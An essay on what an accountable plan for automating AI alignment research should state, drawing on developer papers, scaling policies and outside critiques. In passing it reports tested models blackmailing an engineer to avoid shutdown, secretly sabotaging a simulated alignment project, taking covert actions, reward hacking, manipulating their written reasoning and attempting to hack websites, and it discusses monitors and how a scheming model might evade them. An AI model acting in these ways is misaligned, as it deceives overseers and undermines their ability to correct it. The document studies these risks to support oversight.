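# What an accountable plan for AI-driven alignment research would have to state

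## Handing alignment research to AI systems: the background

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, now expect AI systems to take over much of the work, including the research needed to keep later, more capable systems safe. An AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment research with little or no human help is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). It is hard for people outside a company to judge whether the handover is going well, because they depend on what the company chooses to publish.

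### What alignment researchers do

Many of the failures that alignment researchers work on are mundane. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten that a model in public use could plausibly show. One is sycophancy, in which the model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Another is reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the measure of success but misses the goal behind it, as when a coding agent makes a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

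Some alignment research aims to correct a model's bad behavior. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic tested in 2025, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes how researchers addressed this. Training a model on examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations cut its rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent. Rewriting the examples so that the AI system also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. These examples were quite unlike the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the blackmail test without blackmailing anyone, though Anthropic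 adds that its checks cannot yet rule out a model choosing catastrophic action in some other setting.

Other work uses experiments to find failures before they matter. Researchers build a simulated workplace, give an AI agent tools and a reason to disobey, and read what it does. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that one frontier model secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs of a simulated alignment project at an AI company. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

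There are also theoretical questions, and a central one is how people can supervise work they cannot check. One family of proposals, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, for instance by breaking a hard task into parts that a person can judge, or by having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, doubt that the existing versions will be enough. They see a difficulty in putting the parts back together. If the conclusions about several parts rest on the same shaky assumption, a person can judge each part reasonably and still be badly overconfident about the whole.

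### Why developers want AI systems to do it

The most obvious reason to hand alignment research to AI systems is a shortage of people. By a rough count, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. These researchers work in a loop that Chen and colleagues describe as slow: they think of a possible fix, try it out, and then test whether it also works in unfamiliar situations and leaves the model's general abilities intact. Many AI agents can run this loop at once, day and night, so a developer can get more research done by spending more money on computing power. Early experiments with AARs suggest that this already works for some problems with a clear score.

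Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Length here means how long the task takes a person, and a model needs to succeed only half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. AI agents now write much of the code behind these gains. If they speed up capability research while people alone do safety research, safety research falls further behind with each generation of models.

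Adding more human researchers might not be enough. Much alignment training depends on people judging what a model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, so methods that rely on human supervision will stop working. AI systems might help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Nobody yet knows how much this would help, and the case for automating alignment research depends heavily on it helping enough.

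### The bootstrapping idea

Jan Leike, then a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, described an early version of the plan in 2022. He borrowed the software term "minimal viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He reasoned that people might never solve alignment for arbitrarily powerful systems by themselves, but they might not have to, because they could build a system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

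An AI system doing alignment research would not need to outdo the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas in parallel. It would not need to be perfectly aligned either. It could do useful research without access to the open internet, and even without revealing everything it knows, provided that some of what it offers is helpful. This argument assumes that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one, so if a model produces a hundred research proposals, a person only has to recognise the best.

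Leike acknowledged that automating alignment research might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment. Day-to-day experimental work on alignment resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. He answered that developers would probably automate machine-learning research anyway. Much then depends on the developer's restraint. A company under competitive pressure has reasons to assign its AI researchers to capability work first, and it can defend each step by arguing that a slightly stronger model would be a better alignment researcher.

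OpenAI took up the approach in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that time. OpenAI said the goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It then planned to use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

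The first such researcher had to be trustworthy, so the team planned to look for a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, describes first building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike has since moved to Anthropic.

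Bowkis and colleagues lay out a general version of the plan as a chain. Call the first research agent Agent 0. People confirm that it is trustworthy, and it helps them gather evidence about Agent 1. At each step N, they use the evidence to estimate

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

which is the probability, given everything they have found, that the next agent is not secretly working towards aims of its own. If the estimate is good enough, they deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and so on. The agents' share of the work grows along the way. Early on they write code and run experiments. Later they help to draft the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task comes the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems direct the research and the building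 of successors.

Proponents hope that each agent will be only a little more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it. But this depends on every step being done correctly. If ten successive assessments each carried an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60 percent.

### Errors and sabotage that nobody notices

The main worry about handing alignment research to AI systems is that they may produce research that looks right but is wrong, either on purpose or through ordinary mistakes.

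The deliberate case is a form of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers while working towards them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then hides the evidence. To an outside observer, a trader who hides it well looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and more successful.

OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, meaning they deliberately withheld or distorted task-relevant information. They then trained two models to reason about a written rule against deception before acting. In one of them, OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI says the result is hard to interpret because such training might remove scheming or might teach a model to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside. The training also made the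 models better at recognising a test, and models scheme less when they think they are being tested. OpenAI had no evidence at the time that models in public use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. But an AAR would have unusual opportunities to do so, because its research would shape how people train and check its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without sabotage. Researchers can't safely measure a powerful system's alignment by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. That judgment has no objective score, and people are systematically bad at it. An AI system that learns from human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain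 will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that a human researcher would rarely make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it. Because copies of one model share the same training, many of them may agree for the same bad reason.

People make undetected errors as well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. That delay was tolerable, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

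There are also reasons for hope. Alignment researchers have far better experimental access to their subject than neuroscientists do, because they can read and alter any part of a model and quickly rerun an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors current models make are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is strongest where researchers cannot get the answer from an experiment in time, above all in the final judgment that a more capable successor is safe.

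### Recursive self-improvement and scaling policies

The same AI systems may also do the rest of AI research. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build more capable successors, which in turn do the same. In its full form, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic does not consider this inevitable and is unsure how it would affect alignment. Well-aligned models might discover solutions that people had missed. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of present models might compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

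Developers have published rules, known as scaling policies, that link their models' dangerous capabilities to the safeguards those capabilities require. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) names three: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, gives an example of protections tied to a model's capabilities. By February 2026, Anthropic's most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. The company therefore applies a set of protections it calls ASL-3 to those models, including filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security against model theft.

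These policies now address automated research too. According to Business Today (2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, identifies AI as especially risky if it could take over or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. But a developer can fully comply with such a policy without stating which alignment research it plans to give to AI systems or how it will check the results.

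### The position in late 2026

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" and that people still set its research priorities. It also says that an automated AI researcher can be an automated alignment researcher. But OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Anthropic has published a forecast rather than a target. Its roadmap describes it as plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields including AI. In an essay that Kahn describes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need to build defences the strongest argument for continuing to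 train much smarter models quickly, but also warns that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Part of the problem is that developers check their models by reading the reasoning they write as they work, and this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any.

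## What makes a research plan accountable

A research plan is accountable if it is published, it is specific enough for an outsider to tell when it hasn't been met, someone has the right to check it, and it states what happens if it isn't met. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic has a forecast of when its systems might automate research, but an outsider can't tell from either what to check in the meantime.

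A research plan is accountable if outsiders can tell whether the developer has met its commitments and what should happen if it hasn't. A plan to use AI systems to speed up alignment research is not accountable if it says no more than that, because almost anything the developer does will be consistent with it. To take an invented example, a developer could instead commit that by the end of June 2027 its AI agents will find at least 80 percent of the errors that an outside evaluator has planted in fifty alignment papers, and that until they do, no agent will review the evidence that a new model is safe. In July 2027 the evaluator could report whether the agents had succeeded, and if they hadn't, everyone would know that the developer should still be keeping agents out of those reviews.

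Developers' documents contain several other kinds of statement that are easy to mistake for a plan of this sort. One is a forecast, which describes what the writer expects to happen. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write of such powerful systems, "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". If 2030 passes without them, DeepMind will have been wrong, but it won't have broken a commitment.

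An aspiration gives a direction but no way to test whether it has been achieved. Anthropic's safety roadmap describes its alignment work as "Ensuring that our models themselves do not autonomously cause harm", but no single result would show that the company had done this. A research agenda lists problems and promising methods. Shah and colleagues, for example, call the approach in their paper "a research agenda".

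An accountable plan has to let outsiders judge the research itself, as well as check whether the company kept its binding commitments, which are promises to act in a certain way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires the company to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. The reports are due every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anyone can check whether a report came out on time, but Anthropic could meet every deadline while its alignment research made no progress.

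### The seven elements

For a plan to hand alignment research to AI systems, being accountable means stating seven things:

- The tasks that AI systems will take over, and the ones that people will keep. Alignment research ranges from running a training experiment to judging whether a new model is safe to use, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.
- Milestones with dates. A milestone is a result defined in advance, with a test. Without a date, a developer that is far behind can always say that it is still working on it.
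- The computing power, staff and time set aside. If a developer spends what it promised and still misses a milestone, the problem is probably harder than it thought. If it never spent the money, the miss reveals very little about the problem.
- Trust criteria, the conditions that a piece of AI-produced research must meet before anyone relies on it.
- Triggers with consequences: observable conditions under which the developer must do something, such as stop handing over further tasks. The if-then commitments in scaling policies have this form.
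- The reviewers, what they may see, and whether they can publish their findings without the developer's permission.
- Rules for changing the plan, including who may change it and how the public will find out. Outsiders need these to tell a revised plan from an abandoned one.

A plan could state all seven and still be bad, for instance because its milestones are too easy, but critics could then point to those milestones.

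### Hobbhahn's call for detailed plans

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the organisation that tested OpenAI's models for scheming, urged the companies building AGI to publish their detailed plans "minus secret information", so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought an AI system might replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He argued that even people who expected slower progress should give this at least a 10 percent chance, which was enough to need a plan. At a minimum, the developer would have to stop anyone from stealing its model, stop the model from copying itself out, and make sure that the first AI system to speed up alignment research significantly was not successfully scheming.

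Hobbhahn considered scaling policies a great step forward but not detailed enough. He wanted companies to state where they expected the risk to come from, how much of it they would accept, their safety budget and their red lines. He also wanted leaders to agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for it. He thought companies should tell their own decision-makers everything, tell outside experts the same under confidentiality agreements, and give the public "quite a lot of detail", though he doubted that public-relations departments would allow it.

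He also sketched a plan himself and acknowledged its faults. It lacked the explicit assumptions he wanted from companies, and it layered safeguards without evidence that they would fail independently. It was also inconsistent, since a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra to keep its models' reasoning readable. He wrote that every section could be a 50-page report. His requests cover resources and triggers well, but he says little about dated milestones or about giving an outsider the right to check the company's account.

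Hobbhahn returned to the subject in November 2026 as a co-author of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how far developers have delegated AI research to AI agents. The report found that companies still disclose this information "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics".

### The argument for publishing, and the objections to it

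The case for publishing an accountable plan has five premises:

1. Developers rely on AI-run research to make later systems safe.
2. If that research fails, people outside the company bear much of the harm.
3. Those people cannot see how the research is going.
4. A claim that could never turn out false gives them nothing to act on.
5. Publishing a plan costs less than it gains.

The chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe relies on AI-run research at every step. Google DeepMind is less committed to automating alignment research than OpenAI is. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to accelerate the research, not as the primary aim, but they still believe it will ultimately be necessary for AI to perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety".

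One objection is that nobody can schedule research. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, takes roughly this view. Speaking for himself, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that "we just don't know what it's going to look like" when AI systems can do alignment research, so it is more efficient to work on other things now and adapt later. Two changes of direction in his field support this view. Two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted to add writing about alignment to models' training data to make the models better at alignment research. Many would now rather filter it out, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or show it how to evade safeguards. In 2024, DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into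 recognisable concepts. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that the tool mostly gave negative results on practical tasks and that the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

Holden Karnofsky, who later helped rewrite Anthropic's scaling policy, has a related objection to the word "plan". He thinks it suggests that, as with starting a company, failure is nearly certain unless people meet several difficult goals. He sees a reasonable chance of avoiding catastrophe even without much more effort, and many ways to improve the odds, each useful even if the others fail. So he prefers a "playbook", in which people try many things and do more of what works.

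Karnofsky's point is a good one about AI risk as a whole, where many people can contribute separately, but it fits the bootstrapping strategy poorly. If the first agent is untrustworthy, good work on the third doesn't make up for it, so a developer using this strategy does need to hit several goals in order. Shah's examples are evidence against fixing methods in advance, but a milestone can be a result instead. For example, "Our monitors catch planted sabotage" would still have applied after the shift away from sparse autoencoders. If the date passes without the result, the developer knows it should not yet hand over the next task.

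Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies take the risks while the consequences may fall on the public. AI agents running inside developers have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. The public may not need to read the plan itself, though. In an interview with Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shah argues that judging a developer takes a lot of detailed knowledge. He would prefer a few outside specialists with good access, who could publish a partly redacted report. Wiblin compares this to bank supervision. Most people don't follow the technicalities, but they want to avoid a financial crisis, so politicians fund experts to watch the banks.

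This is a strong argument for having expert reviewers, but the reviewers need a standard to measure the developer against. If they set that standard privately with the developer, the public cannot tell whether it is demanding.

Outsiders cannot easily compare the figures that developers release. Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, while OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Neither figure measures whether alignment research is succeeding. Pistillo and colleagues report that the most extensive independent assessment so far was published with most of its decisive evidence redacted, and that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

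An evaluator at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question to the companies by its connection to misalignment risk. METR therefore could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

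Some of this secrecy is justified. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons contain dangerous information, and Shah doubts that many outside evaluators can protect it as well as Google does. Companies also have reasons to keep their algorithms from rivals. The METR evaluator, who would like all AI research to be open, concedes that full openness would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. A future model may also read the plan, so a developer that publishes exactly how it will test for sabotage may help a scheming model pass.

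A developer can publish the date of a test, the passing score and the name of the examiner without publishing the questions. It can also give sensitive details to a government body in confidence, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. The need for secrecy is a reason to leave some details out of the public version, but the developer shouldn't decide alone what to leave out.

**An accountable plan makes claims that could turn out false.** Outsiders can't act on a promise to "make progress", because they can never show that the developer has broken it. But people game precise targets. Shah says that "intelligence and optimisation pressure applied against a rule will always get around the rule", unless the rule is so strict that it becomes very burdensome. The danger is greater here because AI agents, which are known to reward hack, would do much of the work. If the target were a number of alignment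 papers, they could certainly produce that many, whether or not the papers were useful. Shah prefers scorecards that rate what companies actually do. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, which one person runs, though Shah isn't sure it is useful yet.

A scorecard works well for practices that already exist, but research planned for the next two years can be scored only if someone has written down what should exist by when. Some tests are much harder to game than a count of papers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in AI agents' work and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

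Some of the benefit of publishing a plan goes to the developer. Shah and Farquhar report that publishing technical plans was very useful for organising their team's work, and they credit DeepMind's scaling policy with getting the company to develop safeguards well before it needed them.

A precise public statement can worry a company's lawyers, who then tend to make the next one vaguer. Google seems to be an example. Shah calls the company "very paranoid about commitments", and critics found the first version of its scaling policy weak and noted that it never used the word "commit". Shah thinks this caution makes Google's statements more trustworthy, because the company says only what it expects to do. Similarly, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers to METR's questions before METR received them.

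Publishing targets with honest odds would partly remedy this. Anthropic does so for one of its alignment goals, stating "high confidence" that it will achieve most of the goal and only "moderate confidence" about the part that depends on interpretability. A company that has said it might fail is less exposed if it does. But while disclosure remains voluntary, the most candid developer takes on legal risk that its competitors avoid. This is the hardest objection to answer, and the best answer may be to require disclosure from every developer. Pistillo and colleagues want an American government centre for AI standards to set a minimum for what all frontier developers must disclose about delegating research to AI.

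Several of these objections reflect a wider dispute over how far a company should bind itself. Shah compares commitments to tying yourself to the mast, and adds that companies untie themselves whenever they want to. Karnofsky backed the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, which replaced many earlier commitments with public goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic itself says falling short of these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for abandoning its earlier promises, and concludes in a companion piece that "almost no meaningful commitments" about model releases remain. An accountable plan lets a company change course, but requires it to do so openly and under rules it has already published.

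### Google DeepMind's 2025 paper as a test case

The paper by Shah and colleagues is a useful test because it is unusually thorough and because they expect AI systems to do most safety research eventually. They call it "a roadmap rather than a solution". They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge its outputs. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by treating the model like an untrusted employee and monitoring what it does. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to current methods.

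The table compares the paper's summary, introduction and main assumptions with the seven elements, as they apply to handing over alignment research.

| Element | What the paper states |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Partly. It lists many research areas, but says only that AI will take on "increasingly complex" tasks within them. |
| Milestones with dates | No. The year 2030 is a forecast about AI capabilities. |
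| Resources | No. It calls for investment in several areas without giving amounts. |
| Trust criteria | Partly. It describes types of argument that a model is safe, and wants people to be able to verify AI-produced research efficiently, but sets no standard for doing so. |
| Triggers with consequences | For misuse only. When a model's test scores reach a danger threshold, safeguards must follow. |
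| Reviewers | Partly. It recommends separating the people who attack safeguards from those who build them, and suggests outside partners, but names none. |
| Rules for change | No. It calls the approach exploratory and expects it to evolve, without saying how. |

The paper's discussion of safety cases is the most promising material for a fuller plan. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds, in which a developer argues that a model is incapable of severe harm, that people would notice and stop any harm it attempted, that its training gave it no reason to misbehave, or that researchers understand its workings well enough to certify it. They warned in 2025 that the incapability argument might soon stop applying and that the understanding argument was still far off. DeepMind could set a trigger by naming the test result at which it will stop relying on incapability and the evidence it must have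 ready by then.

The paper also assumes that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow steadily. If that is right, researchers can test each safeguard on one generation of models before the next arrives. But the paper does not specify how large a jump would show that the assumption was wrong, or what DeepMind would do if such a jump happened.

Shah and colleagues were not trying to write a plan for automating alignment research, so the gaps are not failures by their own standards. But DeepMind has not replaced the paper. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that it "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". By then, their team had published a separate roadmap for controlling models that might be misaligned, and DeepMind had updated its scaling policy to version 3.1. The July summary openly explains which lines of research the team has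 dropped and why, which is part of what a plan's rules for change should require, but it gives no dates for what comes next.

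## Naming the research tasks that AI systems will do

The promise that "AI will help with alignment" doesn't specify which tasks AI will do. It would be true whether one researcher used a chatbot to tidy up some code or AI agents ran a whole research programme. "Automating alignment research" is little more specific, since *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* distinguishes three overlapping things that people could mean by it.

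Even a named task can be too broad. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of the training-run checks that researchers give them but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If OpenAI said only that agents do its "engineering", outsiders could not see that difference.

An outsider can check a task statement if it covers five things:

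- The question that the AI system will work on.
- The output it must produce, such as a dataset or a ranking of training methods.
- The person, team or program that will check the output.
- What happens to the result afterwards.
- The decisions that stay with people.

The same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. Suppose an agent lists suspicious examples in a model's training data. If a researcher reads the list and decides what to delete, a mistake might waste an afternoon, but if a program deletes the examples automatically, the same mistake changes the model.

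It also helps to state what the AI system starts with. A system that receives a clean dataset and a working test has a much easier job than one that must first find out what data exist.

### Three types of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, divides this work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Cotton-Barratt argues that people should track the three separately because they differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI system could do.

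Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are aiming for. An example is finding out which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment test. Like Leike, Cotton-Barratt thinks such work takes much the same abilities as capability research, so he expects it to be automated without special effort. So a developer whose agents run thousands of alignment experiments hasn't necessarily invested much in automating alignment research, since it may have just applied its general research agents to a new subject.

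A misaligned agent doing empirical work could report results selectively, or test a promising method badly so that people abandon it. Other researchers can often catch this by rerunning the experiment before anyone relies on the result, but they are less likely to rerun an experiment that seemed to fail.

Conceptual research is theoretical or judgment-based work on what alignment should mean and how to achieve and measure it. It is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress to train an AI system on. Cotton-Barratt suggests several ways to compensate, including choosing good training examples and building benchmarks of conceptual research ability. Errors in this work could do wider damage than a faulty experiment. If an agent proposes a subtly wrong measure of honesty and people adopt it, later experiments can push models in the wrong direction even if they are done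 perfectly.

Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt describes it as engineering, as opposed to the science of empirical research. AI systems can already do some of it, for instance by checking training data, monitoring a model during training, or judging its answers in place of human raters. To automate more of it, developers would need ways to have AI systems work on real models, and data that improves those AI systems' judgment in this work.

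In the most ambitious version, an AI system that is already fairly well aligned would reflect on each change to itself and accept those that made it more aligned. It would have to care about being aligned and be honest with itself from the start, and people would find it hard to confirm either. A misaligned system doing direct work could also damage its successor immediately, for example by approving a training exercise that rewards cheating.

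Designing benchmarks and metrics is hard to classify. Alignment researchers usually do it alongside their experiments, and it is often the hardest part. But Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual research, because developers could easily automate the rest of the experimental work without automating this part. He adds that people might become better at building training methods that produce aligned systems than at measuring whether those systems are aligned. If so, agents that optimised for the best available metric could do worse than people following their best guess about how to train a model.

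Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar distinction. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and he hopes that a huge amount of it would help people safely automate conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who automated conceptual research well would have nearly solved alignment, since the same systems could work out how to automate the other types and how far to trust the results. On either view, a developer that has automated only its experiments still has to automate conceptual research, which is the most important step.

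### Six phases of AI research

A task also belongs to a stage of the research process. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sorts more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six categories in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The categories follow the research cycle from deciding what to study to communicating the results. The paper is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, which economists use to study automation.

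O\*NET's task descriptions are too general for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore split any task whose parts AI systems would plausibly take over at very different times. Developers could use the same rule when they write task statements. For example, they would need to split "Evaluate the new model", because AI systems can run a test long before anyone should let them decide whether the model is safe.

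Epoch AI also rated how far current AI systems automate each task. On its scale, 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks under close human direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, but a developer could still use the scale to state how much supervision it intends for each task.

In September 2026 OpenAI used the six phases to classify the output of its researchers' coding agents. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) gives figures for eight activities, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce). The table lists each activity under the phase it fits best.

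| Phase | What it covers | Agent output per researcher per day, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing a focus: 2,300. Computing power and staffing: 1,500. Continuing or stopping work: 200 |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning research and experiments: 5,100 |
| Build | Code and datasets | Research and infrastructure code: 198,200 |
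| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware | Launching, monitoring and debugging runs: 133,100 |
| Analyse | Experiments and models | Analysing results: 40,200 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Technical help and review: 158,800 |

The three kinds of decision make up less than 1 percent of the total for these activities. Adding research and experiment planning brings the share to about 1.7 percent. Agent output grew in every category between January and August, but OpenAI says high-level planning is still a "minimal fraction" of it.

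The News International concludes that AI is much better at doing than at deciding. The figures show that researchers mostly use agents to carry out work, but they are weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes very few words. An agent could stop a dozen experiments in 200 tokens. An agent that analyses the results may also largely determine what people decide next. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still make the main decisions, including whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, although outsiders cannot verify this.

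The figures also cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. They don't separate alignment research from work on making models more capable, so they don't show how much alignment research the agents do. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the same breakdown for just its alignment teams.

### Combining the two schemes

The next table classifies five example tasks by what the researcher is doing (Epoch's phases) and by what the work is for (Cotton-Barratt's types).

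| Phase | Empirical research | Conceptual research | Direct alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | | Choose which alignment problem to study next | |
| Design | | Design a benchmark for honesty | |
| Build | | | Write training examples in which an AI system reasons about its values |
| Run | Train copies of a model with five methods and test each for sycophancy | | |
| Analyse | | Judge whether a safety case is complete | |
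| Communicate | | | |

Naming only the phase of research, such as analysis, can be misleading. Comparing five sycophancy scores and judging a safety case both count as analysis, but a program can check the comparison in seconds, while nobody has a test for whether a safety case has left something out. If a developer reported that agents now do most of its analysis, outsiders would need to know which kind of task it meant.

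Naming only the type of task isn't enough either. Designing a benchmark is conceptual work, but much of the labour is ordinary programming that agents can do well.

### Three hard cases

The conceptual tasks in the table are the hardest to put into a task statement. It helps to split each one so that AI systems do the part that someone can check.

**Designing a benchmark.** An agent can write a thousand questions meant to test honesty, along with the code to score them. People can check that the code works, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the questions measure honesty. The researcher David Demitri Africa makes a similar point about formalizations, which are attempts to turn an informal concern into a precise definition. He thinks AI can help suggest them but can't yet replace human judgment about whether one captures the right concern, and he doubts this will change within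 18 months. He also advises watching for sudden improvements in AI reasoning that could prove him wrong.

A task statement for building an honesty benchmark could assign the writing and coding to agents and leave the definition of honesty to people. To check the benchmark, researchers could train some models to lie and see whether it identifies them. Failing this test would rule the benchmark out, but it might pass and still miss kinds of dishonesty that nobody thought to train. The statement should also bar the agents that designed the benchmark from working to raise models' scores on it, because they would know its weak points.

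**Judging whether a safety argument is complete.** If an agent finds a gap, such as a way for the model to get round its monitors, people can check whether it is real. They learn much less if the agent finds none, because it may have missed one. The warning from Bowkis and colleagues about honest mistakes applies especially to this task.

It is therefore reasonable to ask AI systems to find gaps in a safety case, but not to confirm that it is complete, at least until researchers have a trustworthy way to check the answer. People aren't especially good at judging completeness either, but if a named person must make the final judgment, outsiders know who is responsible and can ask for the reasons.

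When an AI system chooses what to study next, its output may be a single sentence, and people may need years to find out whether the choice was good. Even then, they won't know what the rejected projects would have produced.

AI systems can produce respectable research plans. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including planning research projects, and held them to the standards they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average across all the tasks. A marking scheme like theirs can show that a plan is clear and feasible, but it is much less useful for judging whether the research question was worth asking.

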